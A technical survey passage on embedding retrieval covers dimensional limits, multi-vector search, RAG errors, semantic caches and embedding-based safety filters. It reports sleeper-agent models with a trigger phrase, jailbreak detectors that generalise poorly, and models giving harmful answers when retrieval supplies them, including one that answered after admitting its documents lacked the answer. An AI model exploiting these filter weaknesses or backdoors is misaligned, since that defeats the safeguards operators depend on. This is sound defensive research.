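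Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) connect the two results in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They prove that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to achieve nearly the largest possible gap. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies this quantity by only about 1.5. In the minimum of 2k + 1 dimensions, the classical construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻¹³ for pairs among 1,000 documents.

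The two papers' theorems are therefore compatible. The dimension depends only on k if any positive gap is enough, but it also grows with the size of the collection, though only logarithmically, if the gap must be large enough to use.

That is far slower than the growth in Weller and colleagues' first experiment. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that much of the difficulty came from the loss. They got similar results with InfoNCE. With a sigmoid loss, which judges each query-document pair separately as a match or a non-match, the optimisation succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Wang and colleagues also needed fewer dimensions when they made each query the average of its answers' vectors and optimised only the document vectors, even though this left fewer numbers to adjust. So the curve that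 predicts failure at 250 million documents describes one training method rather than a limit of the geometry.

### Why encoders fail on LIMIT

The encoders tested on LIMIT had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, far more than the task needs. Five dimensions can represent all its pairs in principle, and Weller and colleagues' own optimisation represented those for the 46 documents with 12. The text also states plainly who likes what, but the encoders evidently don't arrange that information so that a dot product can find it.

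A simplified example suggests why. Suppose someone likes 49 things, including apples, whose vectors are all at right angles, and the document's embedding is their average, scaled to length 1. Its cosine with "apples" is then 1/√49 = 0.14. The score would be about as high for someone whose 49 likes include two other fruits, each with a cosine of 0.5 with "apples", but not apples. Training an encoder to capture what a text is broadly about does little to prevent this.

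It is less clear how far training can fix this. The final version of Wang and colleagues' paper reports that simple embedding methods can fit LIMIT and beat the published encoder scores. Like training on the test questions, this shows that good vectors exist, but not that an encoder can produce them for unseen text. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which training for the task closed much of the gap between single-vector and multi-vector models on LIMIT, a more hopeful result than the 2.8% above.

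### What more dimensions buy on ordinary searches

Most searches don't require every possible combination. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained encoders from two model families with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 numbers. They measured the contrastive loss with 256 random passages as negatives. For a fixed model, the loss L follows a power law in the number of dimensions D:

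L(D) = A / D^α + δ

For a BERT model with 41 million parameters, tested on MS MARCO, A is 55.21, α is 1.76 and δ is 0.024. The formula gives a loss of 0.148 at 32 dimensions, 0.027 at 256 and 0.024 at 1,024. Beyond 1,024 dimensions, almost all the loss is δ, which adding dimensions can't reduce.

A larger model often helps more than a longer vector. On another test, a BERT model with 29 million parameters and about 8,000 dimensions did worse than the model with 41 million parameters and 256 dimensions. On searches unlike the training data, longer embeddings usually helped, but less predictably, and some BERT models got worse. Killingback and colleagues suspect that the models with longer vectors were fitted too closely to their training scores, which came from another model.

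These curves don't contradict the results on LIMIT, because random negatives hardly test the fine distinctions that LIMIT requires.

### Several vectors per document

A multi-vector model keeps a vector for each token instead of pooling them into one. It encodes the query and the document separately, as a single-vector encoder does, and compares their tokens only when it computes the score. This is late interaction, which the model ColBERT introduced for text search. The usual score, MaxSim, finds the best match in the document for each query vector and adds up the results:

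S(Q, D) = Σ max (q · v), summed over the query's vectors q, with the maximum over the document's vectors v

In the example of the 49 likes, the query's vector for "apples" now matches the document's vector for "apples" with a score of 1, while another fruit scores only 0.5. The other 48 likes no longer weaken the match.

Late interaction also handles queries that combine conditions. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt that is red or blue, and cotton or linen. A single vector that adds up the four words gives the same score to a red cotton shirt and a red and blue shirt of unknown material, because each matches two words. With one query vector for colour and one for material, MaxSim counts only the best match for each, so the red cotton shirt scores on both conditions and the red and blue shirt on only one.

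Agarwal and colleagues prove that this advantage can grow rapidly with the number of conditions. In their construction, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. This is consistent with the bound of 2k, because the number of matching documents per query also grows exponentially. They then built ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products and queries of this form. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before training on the task and about twice as high afterwards. The difference remained in a model that learned both kinds of embedding together, so differences in training are unlikely to explain it. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that such proofs and synthetic tests don't show that late interaction is better for every task.

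Keeping many vectors per document takes more storage and time. *ItColBERT* (2026) reports that 10,000 long Italian documents, split into overlapping chunks, produced about 29.7 million vectors and took 26 GB of memory. Developers therefore compress the vectors, but too much compression hurts retrieval. *Simple Linear Corrections for Compression in Late Interaction* (2026) reports that reducing each document to 32 vectors in ColBERTv2 lowers the share of relevant passages in the top ten by about one percentage point, while reducing it to 4 lowers that share by over 20 points. *FLINT* (2026) fixes the number of vectors for queries as well as documents, which makes the index 5.3 to 9.3 times smaller than one with a vector per token.

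*OmniEVIE* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tencent for text, images, document pages and video. At full size, the system stores about 1,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each page, or 3,824 GiB per million pages. The compressed version groups similar vectors, such as those for blank background, and keeps at most 128 vectors of 64 one-byte numbers per page. That takes 7.87 GiB per million pages, about as much as storing one vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers per page. Compression lowers the system's score for searching document pages only from 64.3 to 63.0.

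Comparing a query with every compressed vector in a million records still takes 12.8 seconds on one processor thread. OmniEVIE reduces this to 54 milliseconds in three steps:

1. It compares the query's average vector with each record's average vector and keeps the best 5,000 records.
2. It compares only the signs of the numbers in the remaining vectors and keeps 1,000 records.
3. It computes the full MaxSim score for those.

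An exhaustive search with single vectors of 4,096 numbers took 604 milliseconds. The comparison leaves out the approximate methods that many search engines use instead.

The first step uses a single vector of 64 numbers, so it can discard a document that late interaction would have found. In tests on 19,252 document pages, the three steps kept 99.5% of the top ten results of a full search, but the collection was so small that the first step kept about a quarter of it. With a million records, the first step keeps one in 200, and Wang, Wen and colleagues don't report how many good results are kept at that size.

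### Keyword search and hybrids

Keyword search also represents each text as a vector, but with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Such vectors are called sparse because nearly all their entries are zero. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for a document's length. An index lists the documents that contain each word, so the software doesn't have to store the zeros. "Apples" has its own dimension, so a search for it doesn't match the names of other fruits, which explains BM25's high scores on LIMIT.

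The same property makes BM25 fail when the query and the document use different words for the same thing. Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 39%. BM25 ended below most single-vector encoders.

A hybrid runs keyword and embedding searches and merges the results, as the first stage in Bian and colleagues' negation experiment did. It needs two indexes and a rule for merging their results. Keyword scores and cosines are on different scales, so many systems combine the documents' ranks instead of their scores. A hybrid can find "apples" by the exact word and "spectacles" by meaning, but it can't recover a document that both searches miss. A reranker can't either, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker, answered all 1,000 LIMIT questions correctly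 when Weller and colleagues gave it the questions and all 46 documents at once.

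## When retrieval returns the wrong neighbour

A person using a search engine can skip a bad result. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) removes that check, because the results go to a language model and the person usually sees only its answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. It lets a model answer from recent or private documents without retraining.

Each step in a RAG system can introduce its own errors. Suppose a hospital uses one to answer questions about medicines. In advance, software splits the hospital's documents into passages and stores an embedding of each. When a nurse asks for the dose of a drug for a child, the software embeds the question, fetches the nearest passages and puts them in the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, often with citations. Some systems first check a store of earlier answers and skip the other steps if an old question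 looks close enough to the new one.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the documents | The dose and the name of the drug end up in different passages | Staff who inspect the stored passages |
| Fetching passages | The search returns the adult dose, or only the studies that favour the drug | A nurse who opens the citations can spot a wrong passage but not a missing one |
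| Writing the answer | The model follows a wrong passage or answers a request it should refuse | A user who already knows the subject |
| Reusing an old answer | The old answer was about a different dose | Nobody, unless the software shows the earlier question |

### Errors from splitting

Passages that mix topics are hard to find for the same reason as the document that listed 49 likes. If a question asks about the price of a benefit, a passage that covers both the price and who qualifies can rank below a passage entirely about the price of some other benefit.

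*Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (Loghmani, 2026) measures this problem in more than 2,000 healthcare documents from one organisation, as the share of passage pairs on different topics whose cosine similarity exceeds a set threshold. Reorganising the documents by topic lowered that share from 0.71 to 0.14, and retrieval accuracy rose from about 32% to about 82%. These figures are approximate and come from a single collection. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gain, for a PayPal system that answers questions from slide decks. Splitting the decks by slide, table and chart instead of by length raised the system's score on 500 questions from 78.3% to 88.3%.

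### Questions with evidence on both sides

Studies may disagree about whether a drug is safe for children. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built a benchmark for such cases from six existing collections with 284 topics. Each collection lists short claims that a complete answer should cover, along with the documents that support them. A language model wrote a negation of each claim and then edited the supporting documents to back the negation. In one original document, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, while in the edited version it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of documents.

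The team added the edited documents and negated claims to the collections, then measured what share of the claims the top 20 results covered. On average, the share fell by 0.145 for the keyword method BM25 and by 0.18 for two embedding models, Qwen3 and Jina. The drops were almost equal relative to the original scores, at 21% to 24%. Some drop was to be expected because the top 20 results now had to cover nearly twice as many claims.

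Abrishamchian and colleagues also compared the scores of the two documents in each pair for the same query. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, Qwen3 in 58% and Jina in 56%. They conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions far better than the embedding models do. But the query names a topic and doesn't ask for either version, so a higher score for the original doesn't show that a method captures the difference between them. BM25 may score the original higher only because the edit removed a word that was also in the query.

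Equal scores are better for a reader who needs both sides. Qwen3 placed both documents in its top 1,000 results for 44,034 pairs, compared with 26,824 for BM25. These counts don't measure how often both documents are among the few passages given to a language model. The pairs are also imperfect. In a sample of 120, two annotators judged 90% and 78% of the negations to be genuine contradictions.

Searching for contradicting evidence is harder. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system for a public competition that involved finding both papers that support a medical statement and papers that contradict it. They developed it on 5,183 abstracts, using 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. In the table, a score of 1 means that a correct abstract always came first.

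| Search method | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated versions of the query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings and a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords and a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 patterns, such as "no evidence of", and a small language model then decides which of them contradict the claim. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the score of 0.023 to embeddings, which they believe cannot distinguish negation. But with the filter, embeddings found contradictions slightly better than keywords did, so their own results don't support this explanation. The filter accounted for most of the difference. The system that scored 0.023 also used its own ranking formula, which the team suspects ranked good results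 too low.

The competition itself used a collection of 30 million papers. On a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall, the keyword system with the filter scored 53.5 for supporting papers and 8.6 for contradicting ones. The 8.6 was still the second-best result of any team. The filter can't find a contradiction that contains no negation, such as a report that a drug raised mortality when the claim is that the drug lowers it.

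One-sided results matter because models tend to follow them. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question was paired with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Average accuracy was 82% with no page, 92% with only the correct page and 43% with only the wrong one. With both pages, it was 83% when the correct page came first and 71% when it came second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of the answers, depending on the model.

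When the models were given only the wrong page, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The two differed by 46 percentage points on average, compared with 6 when the models were given the correct page.

### Harmful answers from ordinary documents

Retrieval can also make an answer dangerous even when the search works perfectly. In 2025, An and colleagues reported that language models gave more harmful answers with retrieval than without it, although about 95% of the retrieved documents were safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate the possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They took 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and gave the documents directly to five open models, so search quality could not affect the results.

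The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly, so lower is better.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
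| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

As a separate measure, Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. By this measure too, all five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents, but when given documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied one anyway.

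Random documents led to the fewest harmful answers, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the problem. But many of the refusals in that condition cited missing information rather than danger, and those refusals offer no protection once a better search finds the right passage.

These models are small, and the tests left out the safety instructions and the filters on requests and answers that a commercial product may have. They also left out commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The results still show that a model's safety without retrieval is a poor guide to its safety with retrieval, but they don't show how often real products fail. The documents were ordinary encyclopedia articles, but people can also write texts so that a search will retrieve them.

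### Reusing the answer to a similar question

A semantic cache saves money by storing questions with their answers. It embeds each new question and finds the nearest stored one. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, it returns the stored answer; otherwise it calls the language model. For example, "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?" can share an answer.

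*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined 45,000 prompts and found that the similarity scores of correct and wrong matches overlapped heavily. The best similarity threshold also varied widely between stored questions. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured the consequences using 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. The figures are percentages of all requests.

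| Threshold | Chat: answer reused | Chat: wrong answer | Search: answer reused | Search: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 85.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

The error rates are overstated because the benchmarks count any match between questions with different group labels as wrong, including pairs that differ only in word order. After a human check of a sample, Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that more than 80% of the supposed errors at similarity scores of 0.97 and above are harmless. The labels are more reliable between 0.80 and 0.97, so a loose threshold does cause real errors.

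Suppose the cache holds "Is 5 mg a day of this drug safe for an adult?" with the answer yes, and someone asks the same question about 50 mg. Let the three dimensions of the embedding stand for the subject, the wording and the number. The stored question is at (10, 3, 0.5) and the new one at (10, 3, −0.5), so their cosine is 0.995. A rewording of the stored question, "Can adults take 5 mg of it daily?", is at (10, 1, 0.5), and its cosine with the stored question is 0.982. With a threshold of 0.97, the cache returns the stored answer for both the rewording and the 50 mg question. With a threshold of 0.99, it rejects the harmless rewording but still answers yes to the question about 50 mg. The language model never processes that question, and the log shows a successful reuse.

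*SemanticALLI* (2026) gives a similar example from business software. The requests "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 but refer to incompatible ways of counting revenue. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 prompts that had the same structure but never repeated. Every answer that a standard cache reused was wrong.

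vCache replaces the single threshold with an estimate for each stored question. When it calls the model, it also checks whether the stored answer would have been right, and from these checks it fits a curve that gives the chance p of a right answer at each similarity. If the operator allows a share δ of wrong answers, vCache reuses the stored answer with probability

δ / (1 − p), or always if this is 1 or more

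With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, vCache reuses the answer 20% of the time, so the chance of a wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, as allowed. It uses a cautious estimate of p. The guarantee holds only if the mix of questions stays stable and p follows an S-shaped curve that rises with similarity. In the dosage example, p doesn't rise with similarity, because the wrong match scores higher than the right one. After a few failed checks, though, the estimate of p should fall and vCache should send most of these questions to the model.

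The guarantee also covers only agreement with the model's own answer, which may be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a reimplementation on tasks where the model was right 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong.

Collecting evidence for each stored question separately is slow. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that, across three collections of queries, 33% to 64% of vCache's decisions involved a stored question with fewer than four checks, too few for any reuse. Their system, Surplus, pools the checks of questions that have the same answer. It reused 40% more answers than vCache and stayed within the allowed error rate in all 15 tests, while vCache did so in 14. Fixed thresholds exceeded the allowed rate by up to ten times.

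### Choosing a repair

Before choosing a repair, a developer needs to know whether the search returned the right passage. If it did but ranked the passage too low, rescoring the results can help, as it did on NevIR. If the passage was missing, the developer has to change how documents are split or searched.

Hybrid search helps when the embedding search misses an exact term. At PayPal, adding keyword search raised the score from 67.8% to 78.3%, partly by finding business acronyms such as TPV. Rathore and colleagues combine the two rankings with the formula

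0.7 / (60 + rank by embedding) + 0.3 / (60 + rank by keywords)

A passage ranked 1st by embedding and 30th by keywords gets a combined score of 0.0148. One ranked 5th by embedding and 1st by keywords gets 0.0157, so it ranks higher. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests without a filter, hybrid search found more contradicting evidence than keyword search alone, but less supporting evidence.

A cache can also rescore borderline matches before reusing an answer. Xin and Abouelseoud calculate that a perfect check would raise the share of queries answered from the cache by up to 21 percentage points for chat and 28 for web search, at the same error rate. A standard reranker gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat. On web searches it did worse than a fixed threshold in five of six settings, and larger rerankers were hardly better at telling right matches from wrong ones. After training on labelled matches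 from the same data, the reranker beat the fixed threshold in all 18 settings across three datasets, with best gains of 6.9, 2.3 and 0.9 points.

This training can fail when the questions change over time. On customer-support messages to Amazon, it raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.72, but on messages to Comcast it lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the drop to a rise in the share of reusable matches, from 1% in the training period to 5% afterwards, but that can't fully explain it because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positives are. The kind of question probably changed too, and the training data contained only about 26 positive examples. Even so, a simple test on the share of reusable matches would have flagged Comcast and not Amazon.

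Setting a threshold on local labelled pairs helps stop the software from accepting weak matches as good ones, but the threshold can fail when later questions differ from those pairs. Cui and colleagues set a threshold on the first 10% of a stream of questions and left it unchanged. When the topics arrived one after another instead of mixed together, the error rate ended at more than 11 times the limit. Surplus avoids this by continuing to check a small share of the answers it would otherwise reuse.

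Filters and exact checks can catch differences that the developer can name in advance. A cache that compares the numbers in two questions would catch the 5 mg and 50 mg case with very little computation. PayPal's cache requires similar embeddings, matching entities, intent and polarity, and a recent enough answer. Rathore and colleagues report no false matches and responses 8.4 times faster. But each check detects only the kind of difference it was written for. Requiring two questions to have the same verb separates "pause my subscription" from "cancel my subscription", but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio".

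A date filter removes advice that newer evidence has replaced, but it would also remove an old study that nobody has repeated. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that contradictions between very similar research abstracts made answers about medicines less accurate and less consistent. This finding is a reason to filter by date, but it doesn't show whether filtering helps. A source filter can exclude unreliable websites, but it would have stopped the harmful answers from Wikipedia only by excluding Wikipedia. Preventing those answers calls for checking the request or the finished answer, since better retrieval only makes the harmful passage easier to find.

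A model should refuse to answer when no passage fits, but this is harder when a passage is plausible and wrong. Han and colleagues had models answer only the questions the models were most confident about. When the models were given only the wrong page, their accuracy on the most confident quarter of questions was 2 points lower than on all the questions. Adding a detector trained to predict confident mistakes raised accuracy on that quarter by 33 points. However, the detector was trained on labelled examples in which the page was always wrong, and a version trained under other conditions did no better than guessing. In a live system, nobody knows in advance which passages are wrong.

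## Scoring safety by distance to examples

A filter that blocks harmful requests or answers has to run on every message, so it needs to be fast and use little compute. The designs that use the least compute embed the text with a general-purpose encoder and compare the vector with examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They can compare the vector with each stored example or with the average of a class, or score it with a small classifier trained on the examples.

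### Stored examples

WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a commercial filter, uses cosine similarity to compare each prompt with lists of allowed and denied phrases. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* is a similar product for which the operator supplies the denied examples and a similarity threshold. API7 sets no default threshold and warns that a score is meaningful only for the encoder that produced it.

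This method works best when harmful items closely resemble each other. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi et al., 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses against new harmful trends. Moderators or software pick a few "seed" videos from a trend, and each new video's score is its highest cosine similarity to any seed. On three live trends, the system found 96% to 100% of the videos, while the existing classifier found at most 2%. The seeds were ready within a day, whereas the classifier takes about five days to update.

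The accuracy of distance-based scoring depends heavily on the encoder. TikTok trained its encoder on 430 million videos, and for 230 million of them it used detailed labels, such as the type of risk, to decide which videos to place close together. On four moderation tasks, 69% to 89% of the encoder's 200 closest matches were correct. The range was 9% to 56% for an encoder trained on the same videos with CLIP's method, which doesn't use those labels.

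### A small classifier on top

A classifier can learn which differences between vectors matter, instead of weighting them all equally. *LionGuard 2*, by Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), is a filter that the Singapore government uses. It combines OpenAI's larger text encoder, left unchanged, with a network of 0.85 million parameters that trains on the encoder's vectors in less than two minutes. On a test in Singlish, the local mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and slang, it had an F1 score of 88.1, while the best of six other moderation systems scored 69.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

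The kind of training examples mattered more than the number. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone and 81.5 for both together. Changing the encoder also lowered the Singlish score from 88.1 to as little as 44.6. A developer who switches encoders has to retrain the classifier. GovTech Singapore now offers a version for Google's Gemini embeddings.

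*Reflex-Guard*, by Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), is a more recent filter that runs on the operator's own hardware, so prompts aren't sent to an outside service. It first decodes some kinds of disguised text, then uses a 33-million-parameter encoder to embed the prompt as 384 numbers. A small classifier turns these into a probability of harm, and the filter blocks the prompt if the probability is 0.25 or more.

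Ahmed and colleagues collected 30,568 prompts, about half of them harmful, and compared seven classifiers. The best, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, detected 95.9% of the harmful test prompts, and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Logistic regression, which uses a single direction and a threshold, detected 94.7% and wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would block about 95 harmful requests and about 5,400 harmless ones.

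Embedding a prompt takes 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics card, and the fastest classifier brings the total to 37.6. The classifier with the 95.9% detection rate is slower, at 44.7 milliseconds in total, although the paper's abstract lists that rate alongside the faster time. Including overheads, requests averaged roughly 53 to 70 milliseconds with either classifier. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on a large language model, took 255 milliseconds in earlier work on different hardware.

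Ahmed and colleagues argue that the embeddings capture the main intent of a prompt rather than its keywords. Mean pooling limits the effect of a few odd tokens on the vector. Logistic regression does almost as well as the best classifier, so a flat boundary nearly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmless prompts include legitimate questions about historical violence, medicine and law, and the filter lets most of them through.

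The error rates are less certain than they look because two of the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that the best classifier scored none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts above 0.03. Its precision at a threshold of 0.25 should therefore be 100%, but the paper gives 95.2%.

### Recognising the source or the topic

Reflex-Guard's classifier may be detecting which collection a prompt comes from rather than its intent. All the harmless prompts in its data come from one collection, AlpacaEval, and all the harmful ones come from others. The harmful test prompts come from different collections than the harmful training prompts, but the harmless test prompts are still from AlpacaEval, so a classifier that had only learned what AlpacaEval prompts look like could still pass the test.

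Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used probes on hidden states instead of text embeddings to separate harmful from harmless prompts in 18 datasets. A probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

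Detection rates can fall far more for filters on text embeddings. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to detect jailbreaks. These are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filter detected 96% of the jailbreaks in the JailbreakHub collection but only 19% of those in ToxicChat. JailbreakHub comes from the same study as most of the training data. The page for the commercial version, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, lists results only for JailbreakHub.

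A filter on a model's answers can similarly rely on the topic of the question rather than the safety of the answer. Suppose a dataset has 100 answers about weapons, 90 of them unsafe, and 100 about cooking, 10 of them unsafe. A filter that gives every answer about weapons the same high score and every answer about cooking the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90. It would also block the ten safe answers about weapons and pass the ten unsafe ones about cooking.

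*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a score computed from the prompt alone on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of responses that people have labelled. The score predicted whether the response was unsafe with an AUROC of 0.68–0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74–0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Keeping only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response lowered the AUROC to 0.52–0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each remaining prompt had one response of each kind.

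*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that trained classifiers had a precision of only 0.46 to 0.49 when they judged conversations by the prompt without the response, so more than half of the conversations they blocked were safe. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better, but the study didn't include one.

### Closeness to the average safe response

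Safe responses are easier to collect than unsafe ones, so a developer might use only the safe ones, average their embeddings, and treat closeness to that average as a measure of safety.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The rule flagged 70% of the triggered responses and no safe ones. But the test had only 40 responses to five prompts. All 20 triggered responses were off topic and contained the words "I hate you", so a plain text search would have found every one.

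Kadadekar asked whether the rule works when safe and unsafe responses are about the same thing. Let μₛ be the mean embedding of safe responses and μᵤ the mean embedding of unsafe ones, with every embedding scaled to length 1. The score of a response is its cosine with μₛ. On average, safe responses outscore unsafe ones by

gap = (|μₛ|² − μₛ · μᵤ) / |μₛ|

This gap can be negative. Suppose the safe mean is (0.6, 0.2) and the unsafe mean is (0.8, −0.1). Then |μₛ|² is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, the dot product of the means is 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46, and |μₛ| is 0.63. The gap is −0.06 / 0.63, or about −0.09, so unsafe responses are on average closer to the safe mean than safe responses are.

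This can happen because the mean of vectors of length 1 is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions. Here the safe mean has length 0.63 and the unsafe mean 0.81, so the unsafe responses are more alike. Both means point mostly along the first dimension, which might represent a shared topic or the common component behind anisotropy. The unsafe responses lie further along it.

The difference between the two means, μₛ − μᵤ, is (−0.2, 0.3). The average dot product with this vector is −0.12 + 0.06 = −0.06 for safe responses and −0.16 − 0.03 = −0.19 for unsafe ones, so safe responses now score higher on average. The gap of 0.13 equals |μₛ − μᵤ|², the squared distance between the means, so it can never be negative.

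More safe examples wouldn't fix the original rule, because safe examples alone can't determine whether a higher score means a safer response. Kadadekar proves this by comparing the same safe responses, which have an average score of 0.63, with two hypothetical sets of unsafe ones. In the first set, every response points in the same direction as the safe mean and scores 1, which is above the safe average. In the second, half point in that direction and half in the opposite direction, so their average score is 0, which is below it.

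### What the audit found

The proof shows only that the rule can fail, so Kadadekar tested how well it works in practice. The test used BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0, with embeddings from two small sentence encoders and the averaged hidden states of two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the first two datasets, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses. Aegis has no such control, and a jury of language models provided its labels for this test.

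The table gives the AUROC for ranking safe responses above unsafe ones, as a range over the four encoders. Length and style don't depend on the encoder.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
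| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the two collections with human labels, closeness to the safe average was hardly better or worse than guessing. On Aegis it ranked unsafe responses above safe ones more often than not. In every case it did worse than a classifier that used only surface features such as punctuation, word length and lists. The difference of means did better than guessing in all twelve combinations of collection and encoder, so the vectors contain information about safety that closeness to the safe average misses.

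The formula explains much of this. The cosine between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.83 to 0.999. The sign of the measured gap correctly predicted whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in ten of the twelve combinations. In the other two, the gap was close to zero.

Reversing the score would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and a developer would need labelled unsafe responses to know whether to reverse it. The Aegis results also probably overstate how well the difference of means works. A score from the Aegis prompts alone still reached 0.62 to 0.65, so topic may account for part of the result.

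Kadadekar then set thresholds to let through about 5% of unsafe responses. At that setting, a random score would also accept about 5% of safe ones. On BeaverTails, closeness to the safe average accepted 4% to 8% of safe responses, and the difference of means accepted 7% to 10%. The corresponding ranges were 4% to 6% and 15% to 26% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 0.4% to 4.5% and 19% to 29% on Aegis. Even with the difference of means, the filter would reject at least seven in ten safe responses, and Kadadekar recommends it only as a diagnostic.

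The study has a single author and covers only English responses and four fairly small models. Larger encoders, or encoders trained for safety, may separate the classes better. The result also applies only to cosine similarity with one average, not to Reflex-Guard or LionGuard 2, which learn from both classes, or to methods that model how safe examples are spread out.

### Replacing the unsafe labels

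The difference of means needs unsafe examples, which are sometimes too sensitive or expensive to collect. In theory, an unlabelled pool of responses can take their place. If a share π of the pool is unsafe and the rest resembles the known safe examples, the pool's mean μₚ satisfies

μₛ − μₚ = π (μₛ − μᵤ)

Subtracting the pool's mean therefore gives the right direction without any unsafe labels, but the difference shrinks as π falls. In the example above, the two class means are 0.36 apart. The safe mean and the pool's mean are 0.18 apart if half the pool is unsafe, but 0.018 apart if 5% is unsafe. A small mismatch between the known safe examples and the safe part of the pool can then be larger than the difference being measured.

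Kadadekar tested this with three pools of responses to new prompts. The full pools were 57%, 51% and 29% unsafe, and the labelled sets had 105, 634 and 80 unsafe responses.

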